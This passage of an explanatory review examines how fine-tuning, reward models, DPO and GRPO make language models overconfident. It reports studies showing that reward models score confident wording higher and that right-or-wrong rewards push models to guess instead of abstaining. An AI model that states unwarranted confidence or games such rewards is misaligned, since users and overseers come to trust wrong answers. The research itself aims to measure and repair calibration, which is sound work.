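The sorting seems to matter, because accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the calibration term to all questions or to a random selection of the same size. They judged CogCalib by accuracy and ECE, so it is still unclear whether the method also improves discrimination.

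### New facts and hallucination

The earlier study by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that the risk comes from the opposite kind of training data, facts the model doesn't already know. They tuned a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

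The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had memorized everything and test accuracy had dropped, with larger drops when the training set contained more unknown facts.

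| Training set | Test accuracy, stopped at the peak | Test accuracy, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts only | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known facts only | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Much of the loss was in facts the model had known well. After 50 passes on unknown facts, it answered only 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 96% at the peak. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that weren't based on its own knowledge. If they are right, training on new facts damages self-knowledge directly.

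They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the tuned model answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. Compared with ordinary training, this cut wrong answers from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on the questions it answered also no longer fell with longer training.

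### Whether the two results conflict

Gekhman and colleagues counted right answers, while Wang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a model trained on known questions is right 82% of the time with 95% confidence, and one trained on unknown questions is right 74% of the time with 77% confidence. The second model makes more mistakes, but its confidence is closer to its accuracy.

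The set-ups also differ, since Gekhman and colleagues tested recall of isolated facts and found harm only once the model had memorized the new ones. By then, the model gives those facts probabilities near 1 too, so if Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, long training on new facts should also lead to overconfidence. The 50-pass runs could have tested this, but Gekhman and colleagues did not measure confidence. Both studies also leave the middle categories partly unexplained. "Maybe known" facts gave the best accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' study, and Wang and colleagues left them out of their comparison of known and unknown data.

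Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later investigated the cause of this lost accuracy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 new facts. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

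To find the cause, they taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. In both cases the model learned to answer questions it had known nothing about. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4 points. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. With 10,000 facts, the loss was steadily larger the more closely the model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities.

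This makes the 2024 result look more like forgetting, with new facts overwriting similar old ones, than a loss of self-knowledge. But the experiment tested only questions the model could originally answer, so it provides little evidence about questions the model never could answer, where a habit of unsupported answering would show most clearly.

Forgetting is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot of itself. This cut forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When the goal is to teach a task rather than facts, updating only the attention layers also worked, because the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

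Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the share of new material within each kind of fact matters more than the overall share. They used invented people with four attributes, including university and year of birth. When all the training questions about one attribute concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Including some familiar people in those questions, or adding a small amount of known material near the end of training, reduced this loss considerably.

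That last remedy may make a model overconfident. Known material protects the facts a model already has, but in Wang and colleagues' experiments it also inflated confidence. Dang and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, so it is unknown whether their repaired models were overconfident. Someone tuning a medical model would want to check both accuracy and confidence.

### A medical model and its general-purpose counterpart

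Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general-purpose Llama 3.1 Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 tuned on medical text. Both are released models with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they had to decide whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

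| | Llama 3.1 Instruct | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Identifying jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The difference on definitions could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. But UltraMedical was clearly more overconfident on both tasks, and its high-confidence answers especially were right less often than its confidence implied. The definition task gives cleaner evidence on self-knowledge because the two models knew about equally much, yet the medical model's confidence was a poorer guide to its errors.

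The jargon task is harder to interpret. Only one of the two models was correct on 565 items, and in 563 of them UltraMedical called the term jargon and the general model did not. This looks like a shift in the threshold for saying "jargon", and 367 of those 563 calls counted as errors. However, the labels are questionable. Experts had marked all the terms as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education, but Keng and Sun relabelled a term "not jargon" if its medical definition was close to an everyday dictionary definition. UltraMedical may therefore have agreed with the experts in some of the cases counted as errors.

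Keng and Sun then looked inside the models. The score a model gives to an answer letter is a sum of direct contributions from its components, which in these models are 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ

Here cⱼ is the contribution of component j, and every weight wⱼ is normally 1. The researchers measured how accurate each component would be if it alone determined the answer. The components' accuracy rankings were similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on jargon. Medical tuning seems to have left the relevant knowledge in the same places and changed how strongly certain components affect the answer.

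They left the model unchanged and learned new values for the weights from 1,200 labelled examples. This raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half the gap to the general model. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by a point. In UltraMedical, it almost switched off one attention head and one feed-forward block that had favoured the answer "jargon". For the ordinary word "tablet", for example, the score for "jargon" had been about 2 points above the score for the alternative, and afterwards the two were level. Both components had reduced accuracy on the jargon task, although they were among the most accurate on the definition task.

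This analysis covers only each component's direct contribution and misses its effects through later layers. The comparison also cannot prove that medical training caused the overconfidence, because the two models differ in other parts of their training. Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled medical version but could not get one of comparable quality.

### Medical exams with unanswerable questions

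Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on their MetaMedQA benchmark in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, MetaMedQA contains 1,373 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately ambiguous, fictional or impossible to answer. Each has six options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer".

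The study used three measures. Confidence-based accuracy relates the models' accuracy to the confidence they state. Missing-answer recall is how often a model picks "None of the above" when no option is correct. Unknown recall is how often it picks "I don't know" when a question is unanswerable. All twelve models had serious weaknesses, and they gave confident answers even when no correct option was available.

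MetaMedQA compares finished models rather than the same model before and after medical training. These models differ in much more than their medical training, so the results cannot show whether such training helps or hurts. The same is true of *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, whose twelve models include OpenBio, a medically tuned Llama.

| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
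|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 79.7% | 80.3% |

OpenBio was nearly as accurate as the large general model, but its confidence resembled the small general model's and was no lower for wrong answers than for right ones. This fits the idea that medical training can add knowledge without adding self-knowledge, but one model is weak evidence.

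A reanalysis, *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), disputes the conclusion that language models simply lack metacognition in medicine. It argues that MetaMedQA tests separate abilities, and that a model can do well on one and poorly on another. It tested two general-purpose OpenAI models on all 1,373 questions, asking for an answer and a numerical confidence rating on each.

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
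|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano would have earned a better Brier score, 0.246, by giving every answer a confidence of 56.4%. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than its equivalent constant-confidence score of 0.128. Its ECE was low, yet it failed to flag 44% of the unanswerable questions, so good average calibration on an exam doesn't ensure that a model will notice when a question has no answer.

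The case for separate abilities is weaker than the title suggests, since all the measures improved from one model to the other. A model that gained on one measure while losing on another would be a better test. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) offers a hint of this, since newer or stronger GPT models did not always discriminate better between their right and wrong diagnoses. The reanalysis also does not include a medically tuned model. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) has since used MetaMedQA to test training aimed at confidence itself. The simplest experiment would be to test one model on MetaMedQA before and after ordinary medical fine-tuning, which would address the question more directly.

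## Preference optimization: how it can favour confident wrong answers

Preference optimization relies on ratings of responses, which depend on tone and style as well as correctness, so a confident wrong answer can score well. Researchers have proposed two ways this could make a model overconfident. Reward models may score responses higher when they state high confidence, and DPO may keep pushing the probabilities of competing responses apart long after the model has learned which one people prefer.

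### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced the rise in stated confidence to the reward model. They first compared released models from before and after preference optimization, using a Llama 3 8B model trained with PPO and a Tulu 2 7B model trained with DPO. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over the scale before preference optimization and clustered near the top afterwards. The pattern was similar on five other question sets.

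A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead. Nothing in it refers to confidence, so a taste for confident responses would have to come from the training pairs or from the model underneath.

To test whether reward models prefer responses that state high confidence, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset for testing reward models, and added ratings such as "Confidence: 8" to them. They drew high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, and explained the scale in the prompt.

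| Responses compared | Which scored higher |
|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected, no ratings | Mostly the chosen one |
| Chosen with a low rating, rejected with a high one | The rejected one far more often than before |
| The same chosen response with a high and a low rating | Mostly the high rating |
| The same rejected response with a high and a low rating | Mostly the high rating |

The last comparison is the most revealing, because a poor response should not score higher for expressing certainty. Every reward model in the study had this bias, though its strength varied and it was weaker without an explanation of the scale in the prompt. But a rejected response isn't always wrong. One example in the study is a sensible paragraph on how to clean a car, where high confidence would be reasonable.

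When a training prompt asks for a confidence rating, PPO can pass on the reward model's bias toward high ratings. The model writes an answer and a rating, the reward model scores them together, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If a rating of 9 scores better than a 3 after both good and bad answers, the model learns to write 9 every time.

### Two corrected versions of PPO

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections, neither of which needs to know whether an answer is right. PPO-M retrains the reward model on preference pairs with added ratings, using the loss

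−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The reward model learns to favour high confidence in chosen responses and low confidence in rejected ones. Most of the pairs kept for training differ greatly in quality, because in some mathematics data both responses reach the same correct answer, and penalizing confidence in one of them would be misleading.

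PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the rating from the response, gets a score r̂ for the answer alone, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 with 90% confidence and 1.4 with 10%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%. Confidence now pays only when the answer is better than average.

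The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six question sets. The model answered directly and stated its confidence. The starting model had only had supervised tuning.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
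| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

Ordinary PPO did not worsen this model's calibration overall, although Leng and colleagues describe PPO as harming calibration. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six sets. When a model is overconfident across the board, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, confidence rose from about 94% to 95% while accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed. In Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of six sets, but by less than 0.02 each time.

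Ordinary PPO is also a weak test of the proposed cause, since its training prompts never asked for a rating. The third row is a better test, because a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for confidence and the reward model was uncorrected. Average confidence rose to nearly 100%, and AUROC fell to almost 0.5, so the ratings no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M used the same prompts with a corrected reward model and avoided both problems. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that the bias can cause overconfidence.

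The corrections lowered confidence but barely improved discrimination over the starting model. The form of the rewards may explain this. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in s, so it is not a proper scoring rule. The rating with the highest reward is always 0% or 100%, never something like 70%. PPO-M likewise teaches the model only whether high or low confidence is better, not which value in between is right.

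Leng and colleagues got better results with a DPO version, which adds PPO-M's two terms to the DPO loss. They used it to continue training a Mistral 7B model that had already been through DPO. Average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264, and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609. With ordinary DPO on the same extra data, ECE fell to 0.325 but AUROC was 0.541. A model can therefore learn some discrimination from preference labels, presumably because people tend to choose correct answers, though an AUROC of 0.609 is still low.

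The corrections had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama 3 8B scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Strengthening the confidence term in PPO-C improved calibration but slightly lowered these scores.

### Why DPO keeps widening the margin

DPO has no separate reward model, so it could cause overconfidence in another way. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the margin is

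Δ = log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − log[π(l) / π₀(l)]

where π is the probability under the current model and π₀ the probability under the frozen copy. The margin starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability from l toward w. The loss and its slope are

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

d(loss)/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

where the constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Since σ is above zero for every finite number, the slope is negative at every finite margin. However large the margin already is, a larger one lowers the loss further.

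| Margin Δ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.050 |
| 10 | 0.313 | −0.027 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | −0.00067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | −0.0000045 |

The push weakens as the margin grows but never stops. At a margin of 50 it has about one seventy-fifth of its initial strength, so in practice the amount of training matters a great deal.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), who did not write the multilingual study, base a theory of overconfidence on this slope. They argue that when a model does not know a fact, DPO can lower the loss only by raising the score of the highest-scoring first token far above the alternatives, until the model is nearly certain of an answer it has no basis for.

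The DPO loss keeps falling as the log-probability margin between the preferred response w and the rejected response l grows, but this does not imply that the model becomes overconfident about facts. The margin can grow without w becoming more likely. If the probability of w falls from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹ while that of l falls from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, the margin is about 21, yet the model is now less likely to write either response. The two responses may also differ mainly in politeness or layout, and learning to prefer the politer one need not change how sure the model is about the capital of Saskatchewan. The log loss used in supervised tuning also keeps falling as the model grows more confident, so this property is not specific to DPO. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DPO makes models overconfident about unrelated facts.

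### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their released instruct versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers many obscure facts. Each model gave its most likely answer. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was 0.95 or more. For example, one tuned model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493.

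The last column gives the share of errors among all answers at or above 0.95, worked out from the study's counts.

| | Accuracy, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% → 10.7% |
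| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Part of the increase came from higher confidence overall, because confident right answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common. The last column is more useful to someone who acts only on answers with confidence of at least 0.95. It shows that about 3% of those answers were wrong with a base model, compared with 10% to 25% with a tuned model.

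The fall in accuracy may not be real. The base models were told to answer briefly and shown two worked examples, while the tuned models got the same instruction in a chat template with no examples. Examples of short answers can help a model give answers the automatic marker accepts. In a separate breakdown by question set, the tuned models were more accurate than the base models. Mistral 7B's accuracy, for example, rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Tuning clearly increased confident errors in both sets of results, but its effect on accuracy remains unclear.

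Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the questions as plain text, to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the chat format.

| Confident errors | Base | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain text | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that the changed weights explain most of the increase, but only 15% to 51% of it remained without the chat template. Even then, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The plain-text prompt also dropped the instruction and the worked examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chat format. On the MMLU exam, by contrast, most of the rise in calibration error came from training and little from the template.

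The counts also vary between tables. For Qwen3 8B, confident errors increased by a factor of 35.4 in the main comparison and 10.0 here. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but not its exact size.

Many of the errors are stable. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B again, sampling at a moderate temperature, it repeated the same confident error 68% of the time, so checking whether answers agree catches few of them. Huang and colleagues tried several methods that need no retraining, including cautious prompts and repeated sampling, and could remove at most about 8% of confident errors while keeping 97% of the correct answers.

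### Confident errors at each stage of training

An instruct model has been through several kinds of training, so its confident errors may not come from preference optimization. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the intermediate models of Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for tuning Llama 3.1 8B. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

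| | Base | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Wrong among confident answers | 4.1% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Entropy of the first token | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |

Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length does not explain the trend. Supervised tuning multiplied confident errors by 4.1, DPO by another 2.4, and training on right-or-wrong checks by 1.4. DPO added the largest number of confident errors, but the rise began with supervised tuning.

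This differs from what Nakkiran and colleagues found in the Mistral lineage they tested, where supervised tuning left calibration close to the base model's and DPO damaged it. Huang and colleagues tested a similar lineage, Zephyr, which starts from an earlier version of Mistral 7B. The base model made 186 confident errors, compared with 13 after supervised tuning and 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is misleading because the supervised model wrote whole sentences, and the many possible wordings of a sentence lower its average token probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the supervised model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

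Huang and colleagues point out that first-token entropy fell at every stage in Zephyr, from 3.15 to 1.98 and then 0.70. The first token usually determines which name the model gives in a short answer, but in a full sentence it may just be "The", so low entropy there need not mean the model is certain of the fact. The Tülu 3 results are easier to interpret, but they come from one lineage in which each stage also used different data.

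### DPO with a limit on the margin

The most direct test of DPO's effect comes from the researchers' own training runs. They took the instruct version of Mistral 7B, which already made 1,615 confident errors, and trained it further on 3,000 preference pairs. They compared ordinary DPO with a version whose margin has a ceiling:

loss = −log σ(min(βΔ, M))

M = 3.8 · exp(−H / log V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's first token, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches M, the loss is constant, so that pair no longer contributes to the gradient. The ceiling M is 3.8 when the starting model is certain of the first token and about 1.4 when it considers every token equally likely.

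| Passes through the data | Accuracy, DPO | Confident errors, DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling | Confident errors, with ceiling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 47.5% | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 30.7% |

One pass of ordinary DPO hardly changed the number of confident errors. Another table in the study gives a count of 1,641, which is still less than 2% above the start. Eight passes raised the number by 49% and lowered accuracy, and the ceiling prevented both. This supports the idea that large margins do harm when training repeats the same pairs many times. But the 49% increase is far smaller than the tenfold or greater difference between base and instruct models.

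The ceiling also does more to keep the model from getting worse than to improve it. After ten passes with the ceiling, the model made only 8% fewer confident errors than at the start, and its ECE had still risen from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363. In four single-pass runs from different starting models, the ceiling cut confident errors by 2% to 11% compared with ordinary DPO. The largest reduction was from 102 errors to 91.

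Adjusting the ceiling to the model's uncertainty seems to matter little. At an entropy of 0.9, about the starting model's average on the test questions, the adjustment lowers M from 3.8 to 3.5. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before any DPO and 153 after ordinary DPO. It made 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the best adjustable one.

Qwen3 8B was an exception. DPO produced no runaway growth in the gap between its top two first-token scores, and the version with a ceiling made about 3% more confident errors than ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial entropy. Yet in their main comparison, Qwen3 8B had the largest increase of the five models, at 35 times. If DPO does not raise its confidence, something else in its post-training or in the prompts must explain most of that increase.

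The model's internal information about correctness also remained as the margins grew. In Mistral 7B, a probe on the next-to-last layer separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 before DPO and 0.80 after ten passes.

### Preference collapse and how to undo it

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) connects overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, such a model might give the preferred one almost every time.

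Under the DPO formula, this could happen even if the margin stays finite. Suppose the training data contain many verdicts on the same pair, 70% for w and 30% for l. The average loss is then lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.7, which gives a margin of about 8.5 when β is 0.1. But if the starting model gave the two responses equal probability, that margin makes w about 4,800 times as likely as l. If the data contain only one verdict per pair, no opposing verdict limits the margin, so it can grow further.

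Xiao and colleagues propose that this tendency to favour one response carries over to multiple-choice exams, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. This is plausible, but like the argument from DPO's slope, it assumes that what happens to training pairs also happens on other questions.

Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, was to train each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions using ordinary log loss on the correct letter. They had also designed an extra penalty for calibration error, but it made little difference in this setting and they left it out. They tested the method on three DPO models and on Vicuna 7B, which they list as RLHF-trained. The table shows results on new questions from the same exams, with temperature scaling for comparison.

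| | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Fine-tuning also improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a science exam outside the training data, though temperature scaling did as well or slightly better for two of the four models. Judgments of the models' conversational answers changed little, so the extra training did not undo the gains from preference optimization.

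Plain log loss penalizes overconfidence and DPO does not, so the success of log loss fits the explanation for why base models are calibrated. The choice of exam questions probably helped too, since these models got between 37% and 57% of them wrong, and such questions inflated confidence less in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that calibration and accuracy eventually conflict. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero ECE. Until a model reaches this threshold, training can remove its calibration error without reducing accuracy, but beyond it some calibration error is unavoidable. Nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for a real model, so the theory cannot predict when the conflict will begin.

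To explore the higher range, the researchers trained on both the questions and the answers, this time with the calibration penalty. Tülu 3's accuracy on the same exams rose to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was no better than with the simpler method. Training on the calibration penalty alone drove the model toward random guessing, with nearly zero ECE and 25% accuracy. The study does not report AUROC, so its main results may reflect lower confidence more than better discrimination.

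Xiao and colleagues chose the four models because they were poorly calibrated, and found that the official Llama 3.1 8B was fairly well calibrated in their tests. Their results therefore show that the damage can often be repaired, but not how common it is.

### A study that found little harm from RLHF

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that RLHF largely preserved the calibration a model had after instruction tuning. They used LLaMA 7B as their base model and measured the ECE of its token probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next word of ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

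Instruction tuning caused the damage in their experiments. The damage was greater when another model had generated the training examples, and smaller when the researchers updated only a small part of the model's parameters. Calibration changed in a consistent way across the three tasks.

The disagreement with the other studies is smaller than it looks, partly because the studies measured different things. Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence, and a bias toward writing "Confidence: 9" could leave the probabilities of the answers almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues counted errors above a high confidence threshold, which can multiply while average calibration barely changes. In Tülu 3, DPO added 363 confident errors, equal to 1.6% of all questions. If the model's confidence in each of those answers rose from 0.90 to 0.96, its average confidence over all questions would rise by only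 0.001. ECE would hardly change, but a user who trusts every answer above 0.95 would encounter more than twice as many errors.

In RLHF, PPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the reward is bounded, this penalty eventually outweighs any gain from further drift, so the argument about DPO's ever-growing margin does not apply directly. A reward model that favours confident wording can still do harm, but how much depends on whether the prompts bring out that bias and how strong the penalty is.

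The amount of training probably matters too. A single pass of DPO barely changed the number of confident errors in Mistral 7B, while eight passes raised it by half. Kadavath and colleagues had warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do more lasting damage. Zhu and colleagues may have used too little training to see the effect. Their results and the Tülu 3 sequence both suggest that the problem starts before DPO, since confident errors in the Tülu 3 sequence had already quadrupled by then.

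## Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for right answers regardless of its confidence. Confident wording can raise a reward model's score but doesn't affect an automatic check. However, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Models trained this way also tend to reason at length before answering. The reward seems to make confidence a poorer guide to errors on some tests, while long reasoning mostly makes stated confidence a better one.

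### How GRPO works

A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often eight, and the check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each reward rᵢ with the others by calculating an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / σ

Here m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

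| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training most strongly reinforces right answers to problems that the model usually fails. When all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

GRPO usually has two safeguards, a limit on how far a single update can move the probability of an attempt and an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) set the penalty to zero in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, so nothing in their training pulled the model back toward its original probabilities.

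"I don't know" fails the correctness check, so GRPO treats it as a wrong answer. Suppose a model abstains in one of its eight attempts and guesses in the other seven, each time with a 10% chance of success. There is a 52% chance that at least one guess is right, in which case the abstention gets a negative advantage. Otherwise, all eight attempts get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. Training therefore lowers the probability of abstaining in about half of such groups and never raises it.

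### Why guessing pays, and when it stops

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response on benchmarks graded this way, since even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument in *Nature*.

Their solution is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

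p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model should abstain whenever its confidence is below t.

| Cost of an error | Abstain below | Expected score, 10% guess | Expected score, 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper lists a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

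Penalizing errors also rewards self-knowledge. Take two models that would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered everything, but only Model B can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, both score 60. If each error instead loses one point, Model A scores 20 by answering everything, while Model B scores 60 by declining the 40 questions it would get wrong. Because the usual reward scores both models equally, it does not push Model A to become like Model B.

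Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. A model that follows every stated threshold has what they call behavioral calibration. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) propose keeping benchmark scoring as it is and reporting a calibration score beside every result. They argue that developers optimize what they measure, and that few measure calibration. None of the nine recent model reports they checked, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a calibration score, although OpenAI's GPT-4 report included one in 2023. Most benchmarks already grade each answer,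 so calculating the score would require only a confidence for each answer.

The choice of score matters because Model A could get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by giving 60% confidence every time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge this weakness and note that the Brier score does not share it. But they consider AUROC less useful for deployment, even though it is the one that directly measures whether a user can pick out the errors.

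### Measuring confidence before and after GRPO

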